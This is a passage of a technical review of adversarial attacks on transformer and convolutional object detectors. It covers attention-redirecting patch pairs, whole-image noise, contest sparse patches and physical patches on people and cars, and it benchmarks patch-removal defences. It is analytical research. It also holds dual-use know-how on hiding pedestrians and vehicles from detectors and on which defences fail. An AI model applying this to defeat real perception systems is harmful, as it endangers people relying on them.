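On the two DETR models, which use dense attention, the attack on attention is clearly stronger. On all six DINO detectors, which use deformable attention, AFOG-V does more damage than equalising the logits. Reversing the order of the logits beats AFOG-V on Swin-L, by 1.44 to 2.4, but the experimenters had four patterns to choose from there. So for deformable detectors there is little sign that whole-image noise has to target attention, since an attack that pushes the detector to report nothing works about as well.

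The noise also works across architectures. Both attacks made noise on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, without using the weights of the corresponding deformable detector, DINO. The attention corruption attack's noise cut DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.19, and AFOG's cut it to 17.81.

### The conflict over whole-image noise

By contrast, the supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports that whole-image noise had no effect on Deformable DETR at budgets up to 32/255, four times what AFOG used. Alam and colleagues tested six budgets and concluded that noise too weak to obscure the picture leaves the detector unaffected.

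Differences between the models seem unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The most striking later results are for DINO with a Swin-L backbone, but Yahn and colleagues also attacked Deformable DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and cut it from 44.5 to 4.8 mAP. The two teams may have used different weights or variants, but it would be strange if that made one copy immune and left another with about a tenth of its score, especially since the scores of six DINO detectors with different backbones also collapsed.

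Input scaling is a better candidate. Yahn and colleagues use colour values between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels. Alam and colleagues standardise their images with the usual means and standard deviations, which are about 0.225 for each colour. If they applied the noise after this step, every budget was less than a quarter of its apparent size:

| Stated budget | AP | Change in colour levels, if applied after standardising |
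|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.0 | 1.8 |
| 16/255 | 50.0 | 3.6 |
| 32/255 | 50.0 | 7.2 |
| 64/255 | 46.9 | 14.5 |
| 128/255 | 36.5 | 28.9 |
| 255/255 | 17.1 | 57.6 |

This only narrows the gap. Under this reading, changes of up to 14.5 levels lowered the detector's score by only 3.1 points, while AFOG lowered it by almost 40 points with changes of up to 8 levels. Raising the limit can't make a well-optimised attack weaker, because all the noise allowed at 8 levels is also allowed at 14.5.

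The noise was far from the worst that the budget allowed on either scale, and it looks even weaker if the budgets are on the ordinary colour scale. A budget of 255/255 would then let the attacker change any pixel to any colour. The attacker could turn every photograph black, leaving nothing to detect, yet the supplement's noise left an AP of 17.1.

The most likely cause is therefore how the experimenters optimised the noise, which the supplement doesn't describe. The scores look like those for random noise, which at 8/255 lowered DETR's score by only 2.2 points in a control test by Jayasundara and colleagues. A step size much too small for the budget could give a similar result. Alternatively, Alam and colleagues may have trained one noise pattern for all images, as they did with their patches. A shared pattern is usually weaker than noise made for each image, so the two results would then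 not be directly comparable.

The second row of results in the supplement is for noise with a limited L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. AP stayed at 50.0 for every limit up to 1. Even a limit of 1 is very strict for a large image. Noise with that norm, spread evenly over the 1.77 million colour values of a 768 by 768 image, changes each value by less than a fifth of a level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Noise that changes every value by 8 levels has a norm of about 42. The second row therefore can't support a general claim about noise that people don't notice.

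Running AFOG on the same 40 images and the same copy of the detector, with the budget on the ordinary colour scale, would be a direct check and take about a minute at 1.63 seconds per image. Until someone does this, the better-documented experiments should count for more. Two teams, with different objectives and thousands of images, found that noise of 8/255 nearly disables deformable detectors, and nothing in the supplement's numbers suggests that its attack was comparably strong.

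The claim that deformable detectors resist noise without patches is therefore wrong when the attacker has the weights. The supplement also cites earlier studies in which transformers withstood whole-image noise better than convolutional networks did. AFOG also disabled convolutional detectors, leaving three of them with less than 3 mAP on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark. Because the two kinds of detector were tested on different benchmarks, the results can't show how much of an advantage the transformers keep, if any.

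None of this weakens the patch results, which came from separate experiments. But the collaborative attack has an advantage over faint noise only when the attacker can't edit each frame or doesn't have time to. AFOG needs 1.63 seconds of computation, during which about 49 frames of ordinary video pass, while a finished pair of patches needs no further optimisation.

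## Whether two patches do more than one

The collaborative attack (CP) uses two patches with the same total area as the standalone attack's (SP's) single patch. CP could therefore do better because its source patch guides attention to the target, or simply because it disturbs the picture in more places. Most of the experiments by Alam and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they change the division of work and the number of patches together. In these experiments, the two attacks also differ very little on COCO.

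### Position and number on COCO

Alam and colleagues placed several patches either at evenly spaced points or at random. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* gives these AP scores on a scale of 0 to 100, where clean images score about 50:

| Attack | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Standalone | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Outward pointer | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Inward pointer | 5.5 | 22.1 |
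| Dense-attention baseline | 40.5 | 49.0 |

The pairs did better in both columns, but only by 0.3 and 1.6 points, which is too little to mean much with 40 test images. AP also can't fall below 0, so even if the pairs were much stronger than the standalone patches, this test would barely show it.

The experimenters shifted the evenly spaced source and target patches by "a slight offset" to keep them from overlapping, so each target patch probably sat close to a source patch. If so, the pairs occupied nearly the same places as standalone patches would, and the test also provides little evidence about source patches far from any target.

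The small lead disappears in the test of the universal source patch. With a separate pattern for each position, the standalone attack left an AP of 0.3 and the collaborative attack 0.4. With a shared pattern, the standalone attack left 0.2 or 0.1, depending on how the attacker combined the gradients, and the collaborative attack left 0.2 or 0.0. The collaborative attack left 0.1 in the placement test but 0.4 here with separate patterns, so changing the set-up or training run matters as much as choosing between the two attacks.

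These scores weaken one argument for dividing the work between two patches, which is that the two aims of a standalone patch conflict. If the conflict were severe, standalone patches should have done visibly worse than pairs, but at these sizes and numbers they almost always disabled the detector.

The pointer attacks give a rough idea of how much the harmful pattern adds. With evenly spaced patches, redirection alone cut AP from about 50 to 5.5. With randomly placed patches, it cut AP only to 22.1, and the attacks that also used a harmful pattern lowered it about 20 points further. The pattern therefore seems to help a good deal when the patches are badly placed. But it helped the standalone patches nearly as much as the pairs, which is a reason to combine redirection with a harmful pattern, though not necessarily to use a separate patch for each.

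The outward attack did more damage than the inward one in both columns and in all three versions of the universal-patch test. So without a harmful pattern, it may matter little where the sampling points land once they have left their usual places. Jayasundara and colleagues' attack on attention weights also shows that a detector can collapse without a target pattern. But their noise covers the whole image, so their results can't show how much such a pattern adds to an attack with small patches.

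The tests of patch count give more support to the idea that source and target patches do different jobs. Alam and colleagues found that extra source patches strengthened their attacks, while extra target patches made little difference. They suggest that a single large target might attract more attention than several small ones. The dense-attention baseline, which doesn't move sampling points, did benefit from more targets. These results are roughly what we would expect if source patches have to be near many queries, while a target patch can stay in one place because the attack moves the queries' sampling points to it.

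Adding patches also adds pixels unless the experimenter shrinks them all to compensate. *Area is all you need* (2023), a study of single patches and repeating patterns, found that total area was the larger factor in how well a patch works. A patch optimised for small sizes did worse than a standard one at every size. A test of whether the number of patches matters would therefore need to hold total area constant, as one of the experiments with several cameras did.

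### Pairs and single patches across seven cameras

Wildtrack is a set of videos from seven synchronised cameras around a courtyard full of pedestrians. Alam and colleagues attacked MVDeTr, a detector that uses all seven views to locate people on the ground. It runs a convolutional backbone on each image, projects the features onto a shared map of the ground, and combines them with a deformable transformer. The seven views take the place of the four feature maps in Deformable DETR, so one query can have sampling points in every camera's view. Before using the pointer loss, the attacker has to convert the patch positions into ground coordinates using each camera's calibration data.

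The usual score is multiple object detection accuracy (MODA), which *Enhanced Multi-View Pedestrian Detection Using Probabilistic Occupancy Volume* (2025) defines as

$$\text{MODA} = 1 - \frac{\text{false detections} + \text{missed people}}{\text{people present}}.$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and the same paper lists MVDeTr at 0.915 on clean Wildtrack images. A detector scores 0 if it reports nobody, or if it finds 15 of 20 people but adds 15 false detections. *The WILDTRACK Multi-Camera Person Dataset* (2017) points out that the score becomes negative with still more false detections.

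In the experiment with constant area, the attacker always had about as many pixels as seven patches of 46 by 46, or 14,812. A standalone attack on one camera spent them all on a single patch of 120 by 120. The collaborative attack divided the same total between a source and a target patch in each attacked camera. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* gives the MODA scores, and the patch counts follow from the set-up:

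| Cameras attacked | Standalone patches | MODA | Patches in pairs | MODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.726 | 2 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.686 | 4 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.615 | 6 | 0.241 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.148 | 8 | 0.087 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.097 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.061 | 12 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.058 | 14 | 0.000 |

The pairs did more damage than standalone patches in every row. The gap is widest with three cameras, where MODA was 0.615 with standalone patches and 0.241 with pairs. But the pairs always had twice as many patches, and according to the supplement, the stronger results are due to the number of patches.

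The results are different when the number of patches is equal. One pair did slightly better than two standalone patches, leaving 0.637 compared with 0.686. Standalone patches did much better in the other two comparisons. Four left 0.148, while two pairs left 0.515, and six left 0.061, while three pairs left 0.241. The total area is about the same throughout, so the individual patches in each comparison are also about the same size.

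That comparison is unfair to the pairs, because the standalone patches were in twice as many cameras. The number of cameras clearly matters a lot, since the standalone score fell from 0.615 to 0.148 when the attacker gained a fourth camera and with it a majority of the views. Comparing within rows of the table favours the pairs, while comparing equal numbers of patches favours the standalone patches, so neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing the work between two patches.

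Another test rules out area as the explanation for the pairs' lead. With three cameras under attack, two 32 by 32 patches in each left a MODA of 0.386, while a single 46 by 46 patch in each, with about the same total area, left 0.780. Enlarging the single patch to 92 by 92, four times the area, only lowered the score to 0.657. The pairs therefore did better either because the two patches served different functions or simply because there were two.

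Splitting a patch doesn't always help. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which presents a defence with provable guarantees, compares one patch of 32 by 32 pixels with two of 24 by 24, which have slightly more pixels in total. The two smaller patches weakened the guarantee more than the single patch did only when they lay over the object, not when they were near it or far away. This comparison measures what the defence can guarantee, not how well actual attacks work, and the defence wasn't built for a detector that merges seven views. The result is still a reason not to assume that two patches work better than one.

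*Fool the Hydra* (2023), an earlier study by an overlapping team, comes close to one of the missing comparisons. Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues put ready-made patches on every person in all seven views, and MVDeTr's score stayed at 0.903. They then trained a patch on the detection loss of MVDet, a fully convolutional predecessor. This patch cut MVDet's score from 0.873 to 0.229 but left MVDeTr's at 0.903. None of these patches had a loss aimed at attention, but none were trained on MVDeTr either, so they may have failed only because they didn't transfer.

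Tarchoun and colleagues next trained a patch on MVDeTr, with one copy in each view. They combined the detection loss with a loss on the sampling points much like the inward pointer loss. This reduced MODA by 62.57%, to about 0.34, with no division into source and target patches. So a patch trained on both losses can cause severe damage on this detector too. They don't report results for the same patch trained on MVDeTr with the detection loss alone, which would have shown whether the sampling-point loss was necessary.

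### Source and target patches in different cameras

Alam and colleagues also tested whether source and target patches can work together from different cameras. They put target patches in four of the seven cameras, then added source patches one at a time, starting with the other three cameras. All patches were 32 by 32 pixels. With one, two and three source patches, no camera contained both kinds, and MODA was 0.501, 0.493 and 0.375. When they instead fixed four source patches and added one, two and three target patches in the other cameras, MODA was 0.535, 0.359 and 0.250.

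Three complete pairs of the same patch size, each within one camera, had left 0.386. Placing source and target patches in separate cameras did about as well or better, although that setup used one more patch in total and reached all seven views. The two kinds of patch evidently don't need to share an image, which fits how MVDeTr works. Its backbone processes each view separately, so a source patch can't alter another camera's features at that stage, but the transformer then lets queries from one view attend to the others.

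It is harder to tell whether the patches cooperate, because each series starts with one patch of the other kind already in place. Four target patches and one source patch gave a MODA of 0.501. If the target patches alone would have given 0.52, the source patch contributed almost nothing, but if they would have given 0.88, it caused most of the damage. An added source patch can also disrupt its own camera's view without redirecting any attention to a target. The pointer attacks on COCO make this a serious possibility, and Alam and colleagues don't report a MODA for redirection alone on Wildtrack.

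Scores in the same experiment also vary considerably for other reasons. Two of its series include a setting with seven source and four target patches, where their MODA scores are 0.330 and 0.041. With four source and seven target patches, the scores are 0.214 and 0.000. The patches match in number and size, and the only apparent difference in set-up is which four cameras held the less numerous kind. Either that choice or chance in training changed MODA by 0.2 to 0.3. The pairs' lead over standalone patches with three cameras was 0.37, so a single run with one choice of cameras is weak evidence that dividing the work is better.

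### Missing controls

Neither the 2023 paper nor the supplement reports what a target patch does without a source patch. Without that result, a low score for the pair doesn't show that the source patch made the target patch more harmful.

They also don't test a source patch that points at harmless pixels in a square the size of the target patch. The inward pointer attack is similar, since it sends attention to an unaltered part of the picture. But in the patch-size test on COCO, its single patch had as much area as a whole pair, twice that of the pair's source patch, so it may overstate what the source patch does by itself. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) provides a precedent for a harmless control by comparing each adversarial patch with a white patch of the same size in the same place, to account for objects that the patch merely covers.

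No experiment tests the standalone attack with the same number of patches as the pair, covering the same area in the same positions. On Wildtrack, such a test would use two standalone patches in each attacked camera's view.

### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test on COCO would use two fixed positions in the picture and patches of equal size, and change only what the patches contain:

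| First position | Second position | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square | Grey square | Damage from covering the picture |
| Source patch | Grey square | Redirection to harmless pixels |
| Grey square | Target patch | The harmful pattern without redirection |
| Source patch | Target patch | The collaborative attack |
| Standalone patch | Standalone patch | Two patches that each do both jobs |
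| Detection loss only | Detection loss only | Two ordinary patches |

The first four rows would measure cooperation directly. Let $A$ be the AP in each row, with subscripts for the patches present. The extra damage from having both is

$$A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{grey}} - A_{\text{both}}.$$

Suppose the detector's AP is 50 with the grey squares, 40 with the source patch alone, 42 with the target patch alone, and 15 with both patches. The patches lower AP by 10 and 8 points separately, for a sum of 18, but by 35 points together, so the combination accounts for the extra 17. If this extra drop is close to zero, the patches only add up their separate effects.

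A positive result would show that the source patch helps the target, but not that giving the patches different roles is the best way to use two of them. Testing that requires comparing the pair with the two standalone patches. If the standalone patches do equally well, an attacker gains nothing by giving them different roles. The last row would show whether either attack needs to move the sampling points.

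The patches should be weak enough to leave AP well above zero. If the source and target patches each removed 30 points from a detector that starts at 50, the pair could remove at most 50, and the formula would give a negative number however well they worked together. Making the patches smaller, or limiting them to colours that a camera can record, would avoid this. Using COCO's 5,000 validation images and several training runs per row would reduce the noise. The experimenter should also vary the distance between the two positions, because a source patch right beside its target hardly tests redirection.

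Each attack also needs its own training. In *SpaNN*, a paper on detecting multiple patches, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) divided a fixed attacked area into one, two or four patches. Double patches were less effective against object detectors because the patterns had not been optimised again. Cutting a finished standalone patch in half would therefore weaken it unfairly. The target patch needs two tests without its source. Testing the pattern from the finished pair shows how much that pattern depends on redirection, and testing a pattern trained alone shows what an attacker could achieve without a source patch.

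A further test on Wildtrack could repeat the three-camera attack with constant area, but replace each pair with two standalone patches of about 50 by 50 pixels in the same positions. If several runs gave a MODA near 0.24, the number of patches would be enough to explain the pairs' advantage. If MODA stayed near 0.6, the division of work within each pair would be the better explanation.

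## Other ways to use several patches against a detector

An ordinary convolution always reads from a fixed neighbourhood, so a patch can't redirect it to another part of the picture. Attacks on convolutional detectors therefore mostly use several patches to produce the same effect in more places. Some split a limited number of pixels among small regions, and others repeat a pattern on or around an object.

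### The rules of the 2020 contest

The Alibaba-Tsinghua Adversarial Challenge on Object Detection, a 2020 contest, produced many attacks that spread their changed pixels over several patches. The 1,701 teams had to alter about 1,000 COCO photographs, each scaled to 500 by 500 pixels, so that detectors would find nothing in them. According to *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection* (Liu, Zhu and Huang, 2020), a team could change at most 2% of an image, or 5,000 pixels, and the changes could form at most ten patches. *Code for paper 'Fooling Object Detectors'*, from the team that came 17th, defines a patch as an 8-connected region, a group of changed pixels that touch at their edges or corners, so a thin line of any length counted as one patch.

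The teams had the weights of two convolutional detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. The organisers also scored the images on two detectors that they kept hidden. The score for one image and one detector was

$$S = \left(2-\frac{P}{5000}\right)\left(1-\frac{\min(B,\,B')}{B}\right),$$

where $P$ is the number of changed pixels, $B$ is the number of boxes the detector finds in the clean image, and $B'$ is the number it finds in the altered one. An attack that removed every box scored 1.0 if it changed 5,000 pixels and 1.8 if it changed 1,000. If it changed 1,000 pixels but removed only half the boxes, it scored 0.9. With 1,000 images, a team could get almost 2,000 points per detector.

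Unlike AP, this score ignored where the boxes were and what labels they had. An attack got no credit for shifting a box, and a false box could cancel out the credit for hiding an object.

### Lines, crosses and grids

Liu and colleagues won with 3,761 points summed over the four detectors. Their attack computes the gradient for every pixel and changes the pixels where it is largest. They noticed that the loss for some objects changes a lot in the first steps, while the loss for others hardly changes until later. If the attack chose all its pixels at the start, it would use them on the first group, so it restarts several times from the latest altered image and chooses more pixels each time. To stay within ten patches, it joins the chosen pixels with thin lines.

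The attack scored about 2,500 points when it used only YOLOv4's gradients, about 2,600 with only Faster R-CNN's, and about 3,560 with both. One detector can contribute at most 2,000 points, so the first two versions must have earned at least 500 points on detectors whose gradients they didn't use. Adapting the number of pixels and lines to each image raised the score to 3,761.

The runner-up, DPAttack, used patches shaped like stars or grids. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes DPAttack's aim as disturbing many features in the scene while changing only a small area. The team behind DPAttack later developed RPAttack, which changes fewer pixels.

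Bao's *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (2020) came fourth with thin crosses centred on the objects. Bao argues that a square patch is easy to use in the physical world but wastes pixels in a contest like this, because it concentrates them in one spot. For example, a cross 100 pixels wide and tall, with lines 2 pixels thick, changes 396 pixels and reaches 50 pixels from its centre in each direction. A square of 20 by 20 pixels changes 400 but reaches only 10.

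All the crosses in an image share one loss. For YOLOv4, this is the highest confidence of any box in the image, so each step targets whichever box is currently easiest to detect. Faster R-CNN was harder to attack, which Bao attributes to its more than 100,000 candidate boxes per image, over ten times as many as YOLOv4. If lowering the highest confidence fails on Faster R-CNN, the attack lowers the average confidence over all candidates instead. The attack scored 1,610 points on YOLOv4 and 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, but only 356 on the two hidden detectors.

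Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020) also placed in the top seven, by concentrating on where to put the patches. *Object Hider* describes two methods. One builds a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to the detector's confidence and puts the patches there. The other runs a short whole-image attack on each of several detectors, finds where the changes are largest, and chooses the positions by a vote across the detectors. The team then optimises all the patches with a single loss to lower the confidence of every remaining box.

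These are their scores, summed over YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, with a maximum of about 4,000:

| Version | Heatmap | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Solid patches | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Adding grid-like patches | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Adding grids and several patch sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

The large gain from grids doesn't prove that a spread-out pattern hides objects better. If a solid patch and a grid with half as many pixels both remove every box, the grid scores up to 50% more because of the contest's bonus for unchanged pixels. The last two versions also combine results from several runs, which gives the attack more chances to find a good pattern for each image.

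The four teams' totals can't be compared directly, because some cover four detectors and others only two. The attacks also optimise a new pattern for every image, and a camera would blur away lines only a pixel or two wide. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) argues that patches with a shape chosen in advance are less effective when that shape is unrelated to the object.

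### Two copies on one person

Attacks meant for the physical world usually repeat a printable pattern, often with one copy per object. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, puts its patch at the centre of every object the detectors find. A street scene may then contain many patches, but each is meant to hide the object it sits on.

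Byrd Victorica and colleagues put two copies of the same patch on one object to test SpaNN, their defence against multiple patches. Their single patch is a square at the centre of the object's box and covers 20% of the box's area. In the two-patch version, each copy covers 10%, and the two sit diagonally opposite each other, equally far from the centre. On a person whose box is 100 by 300 pixels, the single patch is about 77 pixels wide and each copy is about 55.

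An attack counted as effective if at least one object from the clean image no longer had a box that overlapped it by more than 50%. The table gives the share of effective attacks on YOLOv2, a convolutional detector, for a standard patch and for one made to look like a natural picture:

| Images and pattern | One patch | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA, standard | 80.9% | 51.4% |
| INRIA, natural-looking | 22.9% | 21.5% |
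| PASCAL VOC, standard | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| PASCAL VOC, natural-looking | 28.5% | 26.0% |

The standard pattern lost the most. The experimenters had not optimised either pattern again for two patches.

On image classifiers, where they did optimise the patches for each image, the share of effective attacks on ImageNet rose from 89.6% with one patch to 94.3% with two and 98.5% with four. But the patches' total area may have grown as well. The appendix describes the attacked area as fixed, whereas the main text describes adding mirrored regions to the original 32 by 32 pixel region. If each new region was the same size, four patches had four times the area of one. The classifier results therefore support optimising several patches together, but they may overstate the benefit of splitting a fixed area.

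### When part of the pattern is covered

Some attacks distribute stickers over an object to resist occlusion, according to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025). If a bag or a passer-by covers one sticker, the others remain visible. But if an attacker optimises all the stickers together, each may come to depend on the rest, so covering one could weaken the whole attack.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *DePatch* that the same problem occurs inside a single patch, and they call it self-coupling. Because ordinary training updates the whole patch at once, its parts become effective only in combination, and damage to a small part can ruin the attack. To prevent this, they divide the patch into blocks and make a random selection of them transparent in each training step, so that the remaining blocks have to hide the person without the others. The number of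 blocks grows from 4 to 36 during training, the share erased varies between 20% and 50%, and the borders between blocks shift so that no group of pixels always stays together.

Cheng and colleagues then simulated occlusion on the INRIA images. These are the detector's AP scores:

| Pattern | Nothing covered | 10% covered | 30% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard patch | 18.6 | 51.5 | 74.7 |
| Repeating clothing pattern | 26.0 | 51.7 | 86.9 |
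| Patch trained with erased blocks | 17.8 | 22.4 | 45.9 |

AdvTexture is a repeating pattern designed to cover clothing of any size. Repetition helped the attack when the test used randomly shifted sections of each pattern. The detector's AP was 36.9 with AdvTexture and 81.9 with the standard patch. But repetition gave no protection against occlusion. The copies don't necessarily work independently, because the detector may miss a person only when it sees many of them at once.

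An attacker with several patches could apply the same remedy by leaving out a random patch in each training step. This should work well for patches that all do the same job. In the collaborative attack, it could train the target patch to do some damage without the source patch, but the target patch still couldn't move the sampling points itself.

### Several patches in attacks from 2026

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares one patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. One arrangement has three strips, and another has only the two at the sides. The attack optimises each arrangement to lower YOLOv3's objectness score (the detector's confidence that a box contains any object), so all the strips have the same role.

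The roof patch has 200 by 160 pixels, or 32,000, and a strip has 400 by 25. Three strips of that size have 30,000 pixels, so this is close to a test of spreading the same area. With the better of two training methods by objectness, the digital results were:

| Arrangement | Average fall in objectness | mAP | mAP with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | | 56.2 | |
| Roof patch | 72.6% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
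| Three strips | 85.5% | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Two side strips | 67.4% | 10.9 | 39.7 |

The three strips did best on objectness, but the roof patch did slightly better on mAP. Random patterns also produced much of the fall in mAP, so covering the roof or changing the ground beside the car hurts detection considerably even without an optimized pattern. The experimenters ran the digital test on only one of their two sites because the cars at the other were so close together that their patches interfered with one another.

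The roof patch worked better than the strips outdoors. In two comparisons with parked cars in sunlight, it reduced the average objectness to 25% and 29% of its normal value, while the strips reduced it to 43% and 75%. The printed strips were 3.2 metres long but only 20 centimetres wide, and the experimenters attribute the roof patch's success to its more consistent visibility.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) gives regions of a perturbation different roles without steering attention. It targets vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Some regions suppress real objects, others create false ones, and others preserve detections that the vehicles agree on, so that the attacker seems trustworthy. The attacker changes the features that a vehicle transmits and places no patches in view of a camera. A similar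 division of roles in images would use one patch as a decoy to draw a defence's scrutiny away from another.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* optimises a single patch, although it calls its method a "multi-patch collaborative attack strategy". The method combines three losses, which lower the detector's confidence, misplace its boxes, and disrupt the step that removes duplicate boxes.

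### Fixed neighbourhoods and moving sampling points

Spreading patches helps against convolutional detectors because, as Luo and colleagues found, pixels mostly influence nearby features. An attacker who wants to hide a dog on the left and a bus on the right can therefore use fewer pixels by placing a small patch on each.

Spreading out the patch pixels can also help against a single object. A detector may produce candidate boxes from many positions on a bus, and if the patch suppresses only some of them, the others can still give a correct detection. On a feature map with cells of 8 by 8 pixels, the 20 by 20 square from the earlier example touches between 9 and 16 cells, while the cross touches at least 25 with about the same number of pixels. But the cross changes less of each cell, so a very thin pattern may be too weak.

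How far a patch's effect reaches varies. Lee and Kolter's single patch suppressed YOLOv3's detections of objects elsewhere in the image, but it covered 4% to 8% of the image, at least twice the contest's limit.

In a deformable detector, the target patch can stay in one place because the source patch moves the sampling points to it. In a convolutional detector, the source patch could still disrupt detection nearby, but it couldn't bring distant features closer to the target.

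The designs differ most in what each patch is for and in the kind of detector they need. None of the experiments removed a patch from a finished set, so the third column is a prediction from how each attack works:

| Design | What the attacker optimises each patch for | Likely effect of removing one patch | Needs a transformer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest patches | Lowering the confidence of all boxes | Objects near the missing patch reappear | No |
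| Two copies on a person | Hiding the person as a single patch | The other copy keeps part of the effect | No |
| Strips around a car | Lowering the car's objectness | The remaining strips keep part of the effect | No |
| Collaborative pair | Moving sampling points (source) or raising the detector's loss (target) | Without the source, fewer queries read the target; without the target, redirection still does some damage | Yes, with deformable attention |

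The first three designs could also be used on transformers, since their losses depend only on the detector's output. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) tested a single-patch attack that used only the detectors' scores, without gradients or access to attention. It suppressed the most confident class in 77.5% of images on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, which is a transformer. The Faster R-CNN result calls for caution, because the paper reports an average confidence drop of only 0.075 for that detector but defines success as a drop of at least 0.25.

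## Defences that find and remove patches

Neither the 2023 paper by Alam and colleagues nor the supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports a test of the collaborative attack against a defence. Three of the attack's four designers (Tarchoun, Abu-Ghazaleh and Alouani) had also helped to develop Jedi, a defence that removes patches from images, so they could have run a first test. The 2025 benchmark of patch defences covers 13 attacks, but not this one. Any estimate of how well existing defences would stop a source and target patch therefore has to be based on tests in which all the patches have the same function.

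### How removal defences work

A removal defence locates regions of the image that look like patches, marks their pixels in a mask, and fills the marked area with harmless content. The detector then runs on the repaired image. These defences differ mainly in how they locate the patch.

Some defences learn to find patches from examples. SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a segmentation network to label each pixel as patch or not. It then extends the marked pixels to a full patch shape, a step that *DisPatch* (2025) describes as shape completion. NAPGuard trains an object detector whose only class is "patch", and Adversarial YOLO adds a patch class to an existing detector.

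Others use statistics of the image. Jedi relies on entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of the window's pixels that have value $i$. A window that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and one in which all 256 grey levels are equally common has 8 bits. Optimised patches tend to pack many different values into a small area. Jedi slides a window across the image, keeps the areas with high entropy, discards scattered ones, and uses an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) to complete the patch's outline. Its threshold depends partly on the image and partly on statistics from clean images.

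PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) needs no training on patches. It makes one heatmap of how unrelated each region is to its surroundings and another of how much its appearance differs from the rest of the picture. It combines the two, and the general-purpose segmentation model SAM then outlines the patch. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Z-Mask finds patches by the unusually strong activations they often cause inside the detector. It compares activations in shallow and deep layers with those on clean images, and masks the responsible area if the excess is large enough.

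Other defences use generative models. NutNet trains an autoencoder to reconstruct only clean images, so it reconstructs patches poorly, which reveals them. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to find the patch and repaint the area. DisPatch regenerates the entire image and copies the new pixels into the regions it identifies as adversarial.

How a defence fills the patch area matters less than whether it finds the patch. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares filling the area with black, filling it with grey and repainting it. Black worked better than grey and repainting gave mixed results, but the differences were small overall.

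### The benchmark of 11 defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested nine removal defences and two certified ones. The researchers used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then applied each patch to 1,000 images. They optimised each patch with full access to the target detector. In the main test, they put a patch on every person to hide them from the detector, then measured its AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

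| Defence | Clean images, all detectors | Patched images, all detectors | Patched images, "DDETR" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | 4.56 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 66.56 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 66.88 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 57.75 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 58.52 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 42.38 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 46.33 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 37.75 |
| Z-Mask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 30.73 |
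| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 36.78 |

The detector in the last column, DDETR, is the most relevant to the collaborative attack because it is a transformer. Without a defence, it had the lowest score of the 11 detectors. With any defence except NutNet or PAD, it scored at least 13 points below that defence's average over all detectors. "DDETR" usually means Deformable DETR, but the benchmark cites the original DETR paper for it, so the attacked model may have used dense attention. The patches were on the people they were meant to hide, so the benchmark didn't test patches that act from a distance.

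Some of the better defences are too slow for live video. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, compared with 71 milliseconds for NutNet and 44 for SAC. PAD also did worse with printed patches than in the digital test, because it tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them.

Defences that learn from examples can fail badly on unfamiliar patterns. Against one cloak-like patch, SAC left the detector with an AP of 4.17. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's images, which didn't include that patch, raised AP to 71.29. Such defences may also fail against the collaborative attack, because a source patch is optimised to move sampling points and may not resemble patches optimised to hide people. The gain from retraining suggests that a defender who knows about the attack could remedy this with little effort by generating source patches and adding them to the training images.

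Increasing the number of patches alone had little effect. With one, two and three copies of a standard pattern, YOLOv3 scored 87.42, 84.04 and 82.09 with the NutNet defence, and 32.20, 29.83 and 27.14 without a defence. Both scores fell by about 5 points from one patch to three, so the extra patches may have made the attack slightly stronger without making the defence less effective.

### When the attacker knows the defence

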